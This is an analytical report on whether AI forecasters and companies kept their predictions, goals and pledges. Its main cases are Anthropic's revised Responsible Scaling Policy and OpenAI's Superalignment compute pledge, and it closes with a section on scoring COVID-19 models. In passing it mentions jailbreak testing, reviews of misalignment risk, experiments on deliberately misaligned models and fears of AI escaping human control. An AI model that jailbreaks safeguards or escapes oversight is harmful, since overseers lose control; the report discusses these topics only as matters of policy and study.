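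Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of optimistic claims about AI, has argued that short timelines did harm. This could be true even if the forecasters stated their odds properly. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. An official who finished it believing that superintelligence was two years away, with China close behind, might well decide to speed up AI development. In the scenario, that decision leads to everyone's death. But the fact that Vance read it does not show that the date changed any policy.

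The record so far suggests that the forecasters were not far too early, which weakens Marcus's charge. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. The general public and experienced forecasters with strong records in geopolitics underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that someone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

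The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey on when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although confirming the result could take several years. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% that September.

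Todd is not a neutral judge, since he published an article in 2025 arguing that AGI might well arrive by 2030. But he marks his own forecasts down too, and his comparisons, which mainly cover benchmarks and revenue, mostly use public numbers. On jobs and economic growth, most forecasters expected little effect by now and were right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a milder conclusion about forecasts for 2025 alone, which it found roughly right on benchmarks and too low on revenue.

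Forecasters who were too slow have so far faced much less mockery than those who were too fast. Nobody accuses the thousand researchers of breaking their word about 2054. When experts admitted in November 2026 that they had underestimated AI, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) was about how soon superintelligence might now arrive. A predicted date that passes without the event is easy to write about because anyone can mark it in a calendar, as Gruber did. When an event comes decades early, people focus on it rather than on those who failed to foresee it.

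People kept listening to Kokotajlo's team after the January headlines. In July 2026, Axios previewed the team's next essay, which proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. In September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety. This is evidence against a strong cry-wolf effect. However, by then people could see AI's progress for themselves, so they may have been responding to the technology without trusting the forecasters any more than before.

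## AI companies' safety policies, goals and pledges

A company that says in advance it will stop training its own models can keep or break its word because it has the power to stop, whereas a forecaster can't fairly be blamed for missing a date she had no power to meet. The longest dispute about a company's statement of this kind concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Many readers took the policy as a commitment to pause, and in February 2026 the company replaced much of it with goals.

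### What Anthropic wrote about pausing

The first version, which Anthropic (2023) put into effect on 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. A model that substantially raised the risk of a biological attack, for example, would need ASL-3 safeguards. These included security strong enough that terrorists and criminals were unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but committed to defining it before training any ASL-3 model.

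Anthropic committed, in bold type on the second page, to "pause the scaling" of its models, or to delay releasing new ones, whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures. It would test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it quadrupled, and at least every three months. If the tests showed that a model was close to the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were. It also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

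Pausing was within the company's control, and the company used the word "commit". It also distinguished commitments from forecasts. It said it would forecast internally what each model would be able to do before training it, but noted that these forecasts were "not hard commitments". A reader could reasonably conclude that the rest of the policy was made up of hard commitments.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it said it was adopting "unilaterally". Version 2.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the original version as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

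But from the start, Anthropic could revise the policy if its board approved, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and if it published the change before acting on it. It expected most revisions to be small. It could imagine "a substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe, and then only in consultation with governments. Ordinary competition did not justify loosening the policy, and Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

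The second version, in October 2024, did allow Anthropic to lower its safeguards because of ordinary competition. It could do so if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would have to acknowledge how dangerous the situation was and press the American government for regulation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that this clause, which was in a footnote, made all of the commitments conditional in principle.

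| | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause | Pause | No commitment to pause |
| A competitor goes ahead without safeguards | Loosen only in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards | Anthropic has not committed to the stronger safeguards in the first place |
| Security against hackers working for states | Left for higher levels | Required at a higher level | Recommended for the whole industry |

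### What employees told outsiders

Many people learned about the policy from Anthropic's staff. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to a mast. Economists use the same image for central banks' Odyssean guidance, the kind that commits the bank. Habryka was commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a defence of the new policy by Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the work on it.

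Habryka thought Anthropic had broken an earlier assurance that it would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and he had been questioning its employees about this. They replied that any such assurance had been vague, whereas the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and he should hold Anthropic to it. Some added that the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Habryka thought such protection was unachievable and predicted that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. Many of the employees told him that he didn't know enough about security.

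In a public exchange, a critic complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would actually pause. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic answered that the critic obviously hadn't read it, quoted the relevant sentence in bold and called the conditions "very clear". After the 2026 revision, Hubinger said that he had only been explaining what the policy's conditions were, not claiming that Anthropic would never change them.

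Habryka compared this to a website that answers a worried user by citing its privacy policy, which forbids sharing private messages. A week later the website changes the policy, shares the messages, and explains that it had only been describing the old text. The comparison is good because the critic had asked what Anthropic would *actually* do. But Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thought Habryka had taken this particular exchange out of context.

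Thomas nevertheless conceded that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, and much of the first version's text, had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than he now thought made sense, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. Karnofsky likewise accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself irrevocably. These admissions are stronger evidence than Habryka's memory of private conversations, because both insiders had little reason to invent them.

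### What changed in version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a policy that separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic remained committed to the ASL-3 safeguards it had introduced in May 2025, but it changed security strong enough to resist hackers working for states into a recommendation to the industry and dropped the commitment to pause.

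Williams and Freund explain that under its old policy, Anthropic started from a high standard for future safeguards and could lower that standard if competitors did not match it. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts from a lower standard and will raise it only if others do so too or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

Anthropic gave three reasons: tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the US government had lost interest in regulating AI safety, and some of the higher requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. On the last point, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the strongest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

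Anthropic replaced the old commitments with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists its plans for making AI safer. Anthropic described these plans as "public goals" rather than "hard commitments" and said it would grade its own progress on them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess how dangerous its models are, including some that only its employees use.

A company that openly replaces a commitment with a goal has changed its policy. It reinterprets the commitment only if it also claims that it never committed to much. Anthropic's announcement mostly acknowledged a change of policy. But its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in an interview that he didn't think the company was "making any kind of U-turn", which is hard to reconcile with the commitment it printed in bold in 2023.

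### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when it adopted the first policy, though he had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He had always regarded the original as a first attempt that the company would improve. If he had expected people to treat every loosening as dishonourable, he wrote, he would have argued for a far less ambitious design. The purpose was to make companies work harder on safety, try out rules that governments might later adopt, and build agreement about the risks. A pause by one company alone was never a core aim.

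He also argued that good commitments are hard to choose years in advance. Preparing for ASL-3 made Anthropic's models more resistant to "jailbreaks", tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, and he thinks the company would not have achieved this without the policy. But the policy may also have drawn the company's security staff towards a few impressive measures for protecting model weights and away from many dull ones that would have helped more broadly. People who think a requirement is unreasonable also tend to meet its literal terms and ignore its purpose.

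The higher levels were the main difficulty. Anthropic's leaders thought that models might well reach the relevant capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years. He expected a pause to achieve little, because the evidence of risk would probably be stuck in a "grey zone". For example, Anthropic had turned on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low, but nine months later, after one large experiment, it still could not show that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought that a company that stopped alone on such evidence would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire staff.

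His broadest argument was that if readers treat any revision as a betrayal, companies will be afraid to admit that a policy isn't working, and will keep bad rules or write empty ones. He thought readers should judge each change on its merits. "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons", he wrote, but he didn't think every policy change should be hard.

Forecasters who change their minds should plainly revise their forecasts. This is only partly true of a commitment, which is valuable to other people because it holds even when the company that made it changes its mind. If people have to judge each year whether Anthropic's reasons are good, they are relying on Anthropic's reasoning, and the commitment adds nothing. Karnofsky accepts some of this, since he wants revisions to involve "some friction", and he had spent a year pushing for this revision.

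### Right to abandon, still accountable

Habryka and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with some of this, but both thought that Anthropic had broken a promise and should lose trust for it. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought that dropping it was the right decision, given what Anthropic was trying to do. Mowshowitz knew of almost nobody who wanted the company to carry out a senseless pause just because it had said it would, and he gave it credit for announcing the change before a dangerous model forced the decision.

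Their argument depends on who relied on the promise and who gained from it. Mowshowitz wrote that people had relied on Anthropic's promises. The change reminded him of the earlier impression that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and he said people had based major life decisions on that impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked Thomas whether Anthropic had used the policy to dismiss critics, recruit people who worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict laws. He suspected it had also helped attract investors, but could not confirm this.

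Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment. He rejected the charge about regulation, saying the aim had been to show that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them. He declined to comment on fundraising. The evidence that the policy brought benefits is therefore good for recruitment, disputed for regulation and missing for fundraising.

Mowshowitz also answered Karnofsky's complaint about angry readers by arguing that only public anger enforces a voluntary policy, because courts don't. A company that treats this anger as a reason to make fewer commitments is therefore objecting to its commitments being enforced. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to accept it because the alternatives seemed worse. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have tempted the company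 to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small.

Anthropic followed its procedure when it changed the policy. The board approved the change and the company published it. Anyone who had read the October 2024 clauses had been warned. But in 2023 Anthropic had told readers to expect small revisions, with a substantial loosening only in something like a global emergency, and its staff had given even stronger assurances. For people who relied on those assurances, the change broke a promise, even if it improved the policy. Anthropic could have avoided much of the damage by stating in bold, on the same page, that it would pause only if its main competitors did.

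### The price of crossing a line

Karnofsky reported another problem with the old policy. Once a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop, at enormous cost to the business. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" inside the company to conclude that its models had not crossed one, or that its safeguards would be good enough. Karnofsky, who works for Anthropic, did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

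A small calculation shows how the pressure works. Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed costs the company C. If it declares nothing, it loses F when the model really is over the line and outsiders find out, and the chance that they find out is d. If q is the company's own estimate that the model is over the line, it gains by declaring only when

q > C / (dF)

Let F = 100 and d = 0.5. If crossing the line means installing better filters, at a cost of 5, the company declares that the model has crossed it once it thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. If crossing the line means a long pause, at a cost of 40, the company waits until it is 80% sure, and at any cost above 50 it never makes the declaration. In Karnofsky's grey zone, where tests can't establish whether the risk is high or low, nobody can honestly be 80% sure that the model is dangerous.

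Anthropic's behaviour fits the case in which meeting a threshold imposes little burden. It called the cost of ASL-3 reasonable, and it activated those safeguards as a precaution while still unsure whether it needed them. Events after February 2026 fit too. Version 3.0 of its policy attached much lighter duties to AI that could compress two years of progress into one, a threshold Anthropic had previously used for one of its highest levels. According to Karnofsky, reaching that level under the old policy would have required a pause or a slowdown. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

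This fits the idea that companies are more candid when admitting a danger has milder consequences, but it is only one case and has another possible explanation. Five days earlier METR, which had seen internal data, had published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so the company may have found the acceleration harder to deny. METR also judged that Anthropic's risk report in August had understated the acceleration, so milder consequences did not remove every reason to play down a danger.

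### How the new goals have fared

Anthropic keeps an archive of the roadmap's old goals, with their original wording and dates, so outsiders can check whether it has changed them. The results below come from the roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), last updated on 19 October, and from *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026).

| Goal set in early 2026 | Target date | Anthropic's own verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Write a report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April | Done on 29 March |
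| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April | Done by 2 April |
| Study the cost of working under extreme security | 15 May | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish proposals for regulating AI | 1 July | Counted as done on 8 July |
| Check systematically that its AI, Claude, follows its published principles | 1 October | Partly done, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Done in October 2026 |

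The jailbreak result is the most convincing because Anthropic had described the test in advance. Its automated system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions and three generations of filters. The system took a day or two each time, while the humans took weeks or months.

The goal about Claude's principles went less well. Anthropic had intended to test its alignment arguments thoroughly by trying its methods on deliberately misaligned models, but reported doing less of this than it had intended. It had also planned to check a sample of its training data for conflicts with the principles, but stopped doing so routinely when the checks found nothing new. It then retired the goal while it considered which goals would be more useful. In the roadmap, Anthropic commits to trying not to weaken a goal "because we simply can't execute". Outsiders can't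 tell whether that was the reason here, because the company itself sets the goal, does the work and writes the explanation.

The description "broadly achieved" is also open to question, because the security study was supposed to include physical controls, which Anthropic said it had mostly left aside for other work. Ten days before the deadline, it had moved the date to put staff on more urgent security improvements. That is a good reason for missing a goal, but a customer who had planned around 15 May might not have accepted it as a reason for missing a commitment.

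Anthropic attached forecasts to many of its goals, such as "highly confident" for the data report and "moderate confidence" for the jailbreak system. It had expressed high confidence in the part of the Claude goal that fell short, and only moderate confidence in a part that it says went well, which involved looking inside models to see how they work. There are too few goals to judge its calibration well. If it gave percentages instead, readers could eventually calculate a Brier score.

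In a second post under the same title, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic now had public goals that were not commitments, as well as stated commitments that he didn't consider commitments. He wrote, "We need new words for things," but the existing words would be enough if the company used each with only one meaning.

Outside reviewers have been more critical than Anthropic itself. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that AI companies' safety frameworks "have weak teeth", with too few numerical thresholds and independent audits, though it credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework. In October, METR reviewed the section on misaligned models in one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. METR thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited.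 It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Under Anthropic's old policy, such a finding might have led to a dispute over whether the company had to pause, but now the company can go on to publish its next report.

### OpenAI's four years and 20%

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years but said it might not succeed. It also pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had already secured to work on the problem over those four years.

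OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power was a commitment, because the company controls how its computers are used. Its goal was not a commitment, since reaching it depended on how hard a scientific problem was. The pledge also made the goal believable, because devoting that much computing power would have been good evidence that OpenAI was trying to reach it.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. The four-year deadline is July 2027, so the goal formally remains open, although the team meant to reach it no longer exists.

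The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, 20% of that would be 20 units. If it then used 25 units in the first year, 50 in the second, 100 in the third and 200 in the fourth, those 20 units would be only about 5% of the 375 used over the four years. People who remembered the pledge as "20% of OpenAI's compute" would have expected 75 units.

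In the summer of 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company, and presented this as what OpenAI had said the year before. The new version may have promised more computing, because it was no longer tied to what the company had secured by July 2023. But it also allowed more uses, because "safety efforts" can include filters for products already on sale, while the original pledge was for controlling superintelligence. OpenAI had published no accounts showing whether it had kept either pledge.

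### A research intern by September

OpenAI was more careful in October 2025, when Altman wrote that the company aimed to automate AI research by March 2028 and had set an internal goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal", and said OpenAI was publishing it because the public had an interest in knowing.

He gave this caveat in advance, so it would be unfair to call a miss a broken promise. The statement also can't be scored as a forecast, because he gave no probability.

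The first date has passed, but Altman's announcement does not settle whether OpenAI met the goal, because he did not define "intern". Some human interns need help every hour, and others run a small project by themselves for a summer. A system that writes and runs experiments when a researcher describes them would match the first kind of intern but not the second. As with Amodei's "90% of the code", OpenAI and its critics can each choose the meaning that suits them. Altman would have prevented this by naming a few tasks that the intern had to complete. The 2028 goal also lacks such tasks, but there is still time to name them.

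### Scoring promises to the White House

Vague wording causes similar trouble when many companies sign the same text. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. Nine more companies signed later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

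Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the highest score, 83%, while the 16 companies averaged a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of protection, and companies have a decent reason not to publish exactly how they guard their models, since hackers could use the details.

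Vague wording made scoring harder, because Wang and colleagues had to decide for themselves what several commitments required. For instance, the companies had agreed to "invest in" cybersecurity for model weights, which a company could arguably do by spending even a small sum. Wang and colleagues recommended that commitments be more precise and that companies disclose how they meet them in a form others can verify.

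These results suggest that commitments are not always better than goals. Anthropic's roadmap is non-binding, yet outsiders can tell fairly exactly which parts the company has met. The White House pledges were called "commitments", a stronger word, but after two years four researchers using a rubric could often establish only whether a company had published something relevant.

### November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees "even as it has quietly weakened its safety pledges". They concluded that it "is not a safe AI company".

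Anthropic openly weakened its pledges. It announced version 3.0 of its safety policy on its website, and Karnofsky published thousands of words explaining why the company had dropped its implied commitment to pause. The charge about investors is more serious, because *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share sale raised more than $81 billion. But the pledge had been gone for nine months by then, and investors could have read about the change in the newspapers.

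More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, including Nate Soares, who heads an institute that warns of extinction from AI, and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of building AI faster. These two are unlikely to agree on whether Anthropic should have kept its commitment to pause. Their signatures show that distrust of the company is widespread, but not that the signatories agree about its obligations to them.

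Twelve days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The first essay had called for a slowdown in AI development, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In the sequel, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation required better security and alignment than Anthropic had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would also hold back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

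The delay resembles what Anthropic committed to in 2023, which was to stop when safeguards fell behind. Anthropic chose to delay nine months after deleting that commitment. Karnofsky can cite the delay to support his earlier argument that a pause could be right in some circumstances, even though nobody should promise one in advance. In April, Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly".

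It is debatable whether a six-week delay is substantial. Amodei called it "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The two views are compatible, because a delay can set one company back considerably while barely slowing the field.

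Amodei wrote that the pause would last "at least six weeks", but the headline of StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, omits "at least". Some people will say that Anthropic missed its date if it needs ten weeks to reach its new standard, and they may say that it kept its word if it resumes after six weeks with the work unfinished.

Amodei's other statements differ in how much they bind Anthropic. The 14-day wait is a trial that the company can end. The hold on releases is firmer, but Anthropic will decide when the filters are good enough. He also wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic has the power to stop, but Amodei named no test result or level of risk that would change this belief, so outsiders could not show that it was time to stop.

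## Pandemic models read as predictions

Unlike AI companies, epidemic modellers have no control over what they model. But the people who read their results can change the course of an epidemic, and in March 2020 many did.

### Half a million deaths

In *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated how Covid-19 might spread through Great Britain and the United States under different policies. The paper is better known as Report 9, its number in a series from Imperial College London. It came out on 16 March 2020, a week before Britain's first lockdown.

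| Scenario | Deaths in Great Britain | Deaths in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| No controls, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
| Mitigation: isolate the sick, quarantine their households, keep over-70s apart | About 250,000 | 1.1–1.2 million |
| Suppression: distancing for everyone, switched on and off over two years | 5,600–120,000 | No totals given |

Mitigation slows an epidemic without stopping it, while suppression reduces cases and keeps them low. The range for suppression is wide because Ferguson and colleagues varied how contagious the virus was, which measures governments used and how early they used them.

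The first row is a scenario, and Ferguson and colleagues called its condition "unlikely". They also wrote that people would very probably change their behaviour even if no government told them to. But they used the word "predict" for the totals, which made the condition easier to overlook.

President Trump soon used the American figure as a benchmark for the country's response. According to a White House transcript of 29 March, he told reporters that 2.2 million people could have died "if we did nothing". If the country held deaths to between 100,000 and 200,000, he said, "we all, together, have done a very good job". Almost any real outcome would look good compared with such an unlikely scenario. At the same briefing, a reporter asked whether it had been a mistake to suggest reopening the country by Easter. Trump replied that Easter had been "just an aspiration".

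A news report reproduced in KFF Health News' *Trump Warns That ‘Hard Days Lie Ahead’* called the 2.2 million "an entirely hypothetical scenario". But critics of lockdowns later compared the two large figures with the recorded deaths and called Report 9 a failed prediction. The United Kingdom recorded more than 160,000 deaths in the two years after the report, and the United States more than 950,000. By the same method, one could equally call the report too optimistic, since the British total was higher than in every suppression scenario.

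The critics have a better argument in Sweden, which never had a full lockdown in 2020. Report 9's first scenario implies that about 0.8% of the population would die, or roughly 80,000 Swedes, but Sweden recorded about 18,000 deaths in two years. The scenario's condition did not hold there either, because Swedes stayed at home more and their government banned large gatherings. But ministers deciding on a lockdown needed to know what would happen without one if people became more cautious out of fear. Ferguson and colleagues expected people to react, yet gave no death total for that case.

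The same gap weakens a claim that favours the modellers. Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* compares recorded deaths with those in a model without interventions. If many people would have kept their distance without being told to, policy did not save all of those 3.1 million lives.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast defeats itself when people believe it and act in ways that stop it from coming true. Suppose 500,000 people would die if nobody reacted, and every 100,000 deaths in the forecast frighten people into precautions that save 80,000 lives. A forecast of 500,000 then leads to only 100,000 deaths, while a reassuring forecast of 100,000 leads to 420,000. If D is the forecast, it comes true only when

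D = 500,000 − 0.8D

which makes D about 278,000. A modeller who wanted a good score would publish that number, and one who wanted to save lives might prefer to publish 500,000. She can avoid the choice by publishing a scenario. "500,000 if nobody reacts" stays true whatever people do next, and looks false only after someone has dropped the condition.

Nobody knows in advance how strongly people will react, and their reaction is hard to measure even afterwards. When the Omicron variant reached Britain in December 2021, its growth seemed to slow just before Christmas. *One hundred and first SAGE meeting on COVID-19, 23 December 2021* (2021), the minutes of the British government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), lists several possible reasons. People might have been taking fewer risks before the holiday, new government measures might have been working, or the virus might have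 been spreading at different speeds in different groups.

### A forecast with a condition attached

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, published its first estimate of American deaths ten days after Report 9. *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator days and deaths* (2020) estimated 81,114 deaths over four months, provided that every state introduced social distancing within a week and kept it up. IHME lowered its estimate in April, according to an IHME statement quoted in The Daily Wire's *Top COVID-19 Model Significantly Lowers U.S. Death Toll Estimate*, and more than doubled it in May, according to Dyer's BMJ news report *Covid-19*.

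| Published in 2020 | Deaths by about the start of August | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242–162,106 |
| 17 April | 60,308 | 34,063–140,381 |
| 4 May | 134,475 | 95,092–242,890 |

The country had recorded a little over 155,000 deaths by early August. That is within the first and last ranges but above the April range, which drew most of the criticism.

The White House relied heavily on IHME. On 29 March Deborah Birx, who coordinated its response to the virus, said IHME had independently reached the same numbers as her team. When she presented the model two days later, she warned that it "assumes full mitigation", according to the White House transcript. In April, Trump offered hope of fewer than 60,000 deaths. After the count passed 65,000, he said the country would lose 75,000 to 100,000 people, as Dyer reported.

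Whether IHME's projection failed depends partly on whether it was a forecast or a scenario. Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, argues that it was a scenario. IHME's website headed the figures "assuming full social distancing through May 2020", and much of the country never had restrictions that strict. On this reading, 60,000 deaths was close to a best case, and Americans should have found it alarming. Schroeder also thinks the White House misused the model by citing it to support a much shorter period of distancing than IHME had assumed.

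Schroeder had been a visiting fellow at IHME and had written with its director, Christopher Murray, though he had not discussed the model with anyone there. He reports the evidence against his own view. Murray told critics, "We were willing to make a forecast," and was surprised that most states had not imposed the restrictions. That suggests Murray expected the condition to hold. If so, the total was a forecast, and part of Murray's mistake was about politics.

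The distancing condition can't excuse IHME's forecasts for the following day. People who die of Covid-19 usually caught it weeks earlier, so ignoring distancing on Monday hardly changes Tuesday's deaths. Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, checked these next-day forecasts state by state. Reported deaths should have fallen outside IHME's 95% ranges in about 5% of states. From 30 March to 2 April, they did so in between 51% and 76% of states, depending on the day. Some states reported deaths in irregular batches, but a good range should allow for that.

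For most of April, far more states had outcomes inside IHME's ranges, but Marchant and colleagues found that IHME had made the ranges much wider and that its central estimates had not improved. When IHME narrowed the ranges again in early May, the share of states with outcomes inside them fell to between 23% and 55%. An audience that checks only whether the outcome fell inside the range, as many participants did in the flood experiments, would have credited IHME in April with an improvement that came mostly from wider ranges.

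### Scoring 28 models

The Forecast Hub, which the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, collected forecasts from many teams and kept them so that nobody could revise them later. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models that forecast weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead. The evaluation covered 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021, and more than half a million predictions.

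The score they used, the weighted interval score, penalises a forecaster both for wide ranges and for outcomes outside them. For a single 95% range it is

width of the range + 40 × distance by which the outcome missed it

Suppose one team forecasts 800 to 1,200 deaths and another forecasts 600 to 1,400. Lower scores are better. If 1,000 people die, each team's score is the width of its range, so the first scores 400 and the second 800. If 1,250 die, the first team gets 40 more points for each of the 50 deaths above its range, which raises its score to 2,400, while the second team's stays at 800. The full score combines several ranges with the error of the central estimate. Because wider ranges add points, a team could not improve its score simply by widening them, which is how IHME had improved its coverage in April 2020.

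Cramer and colleagues compared every model with a simple baseline, which took the latest week's deaths as its central estimate for the weeks ahead. The table shows five of the 28 models.

| Forecast | Error (baseline = 1) | Outcomes inside 95% range | Outcomes inside 50% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible models combined | 0.61 | 90% | 53% |
| UMass-MechBayes, the best single model | 0.63 | 93% | 56% |
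| IHME | 0.79 | 59% | 25% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% | 51% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% | 9% |

The combined forecast had 39% less error than the baseline and was the only one to beat it in every state and territory. It was seldom the best forecast for a particular place and week, but it was rarely among the worst. IHME's model beat the baseline even though its ranges were far too narrow, so an overconfident forecast can still be useful. Nine of the models did no better than assuming that next week would be like this one.

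Even the combined forecast did badly when the epidemic changed direction. It tended to be too low as deaths rose and too high as they fell. During some waves, including those in Florida and North Dakota, its 95% ranges contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. Cramer and colleagues warn against judging models only on such turning points, which would recreate the forecaster's dilemma.

The Hub had asked for unconditional forecasts, which are supposed to allow for every possible change in policy and behaviour. In practice, most teams made assumptions about both. This did little harm a week or two ahead, but error grew by about 76% between one week and four. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead, error at that range was roughly three to four times the one-week level. Ministers planning for a winter therefore had little choice but to use scenarios.

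### The reasonable worst case

British emergency planners prepare for a "reasonable worst case", meant to be the worst that could plausibly happen. In July 2009 the government's worst-case figure for swine flu was 65,000 deaths. This was based on assumptions that 30% of about 62 million people would fall ill and that 0.35% of those would die. Newspapers reported the result as a possible death toll. The government cut the figure to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October, and an official review by Deirdre Hine later recorded 457 deaths.

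Deaths should usually fall well below a worst case, so the gap alone does not show that planners were careless. Nobody could check their calibration either, because they gave no probability of exceeding 65,000 deaths. But people could soon check the fatality rate they had assumed, and it was much too high. By the end of 2009, English data suggested that about 0.026% of people who fell ill had died, less than a tenth of the assumed rate.

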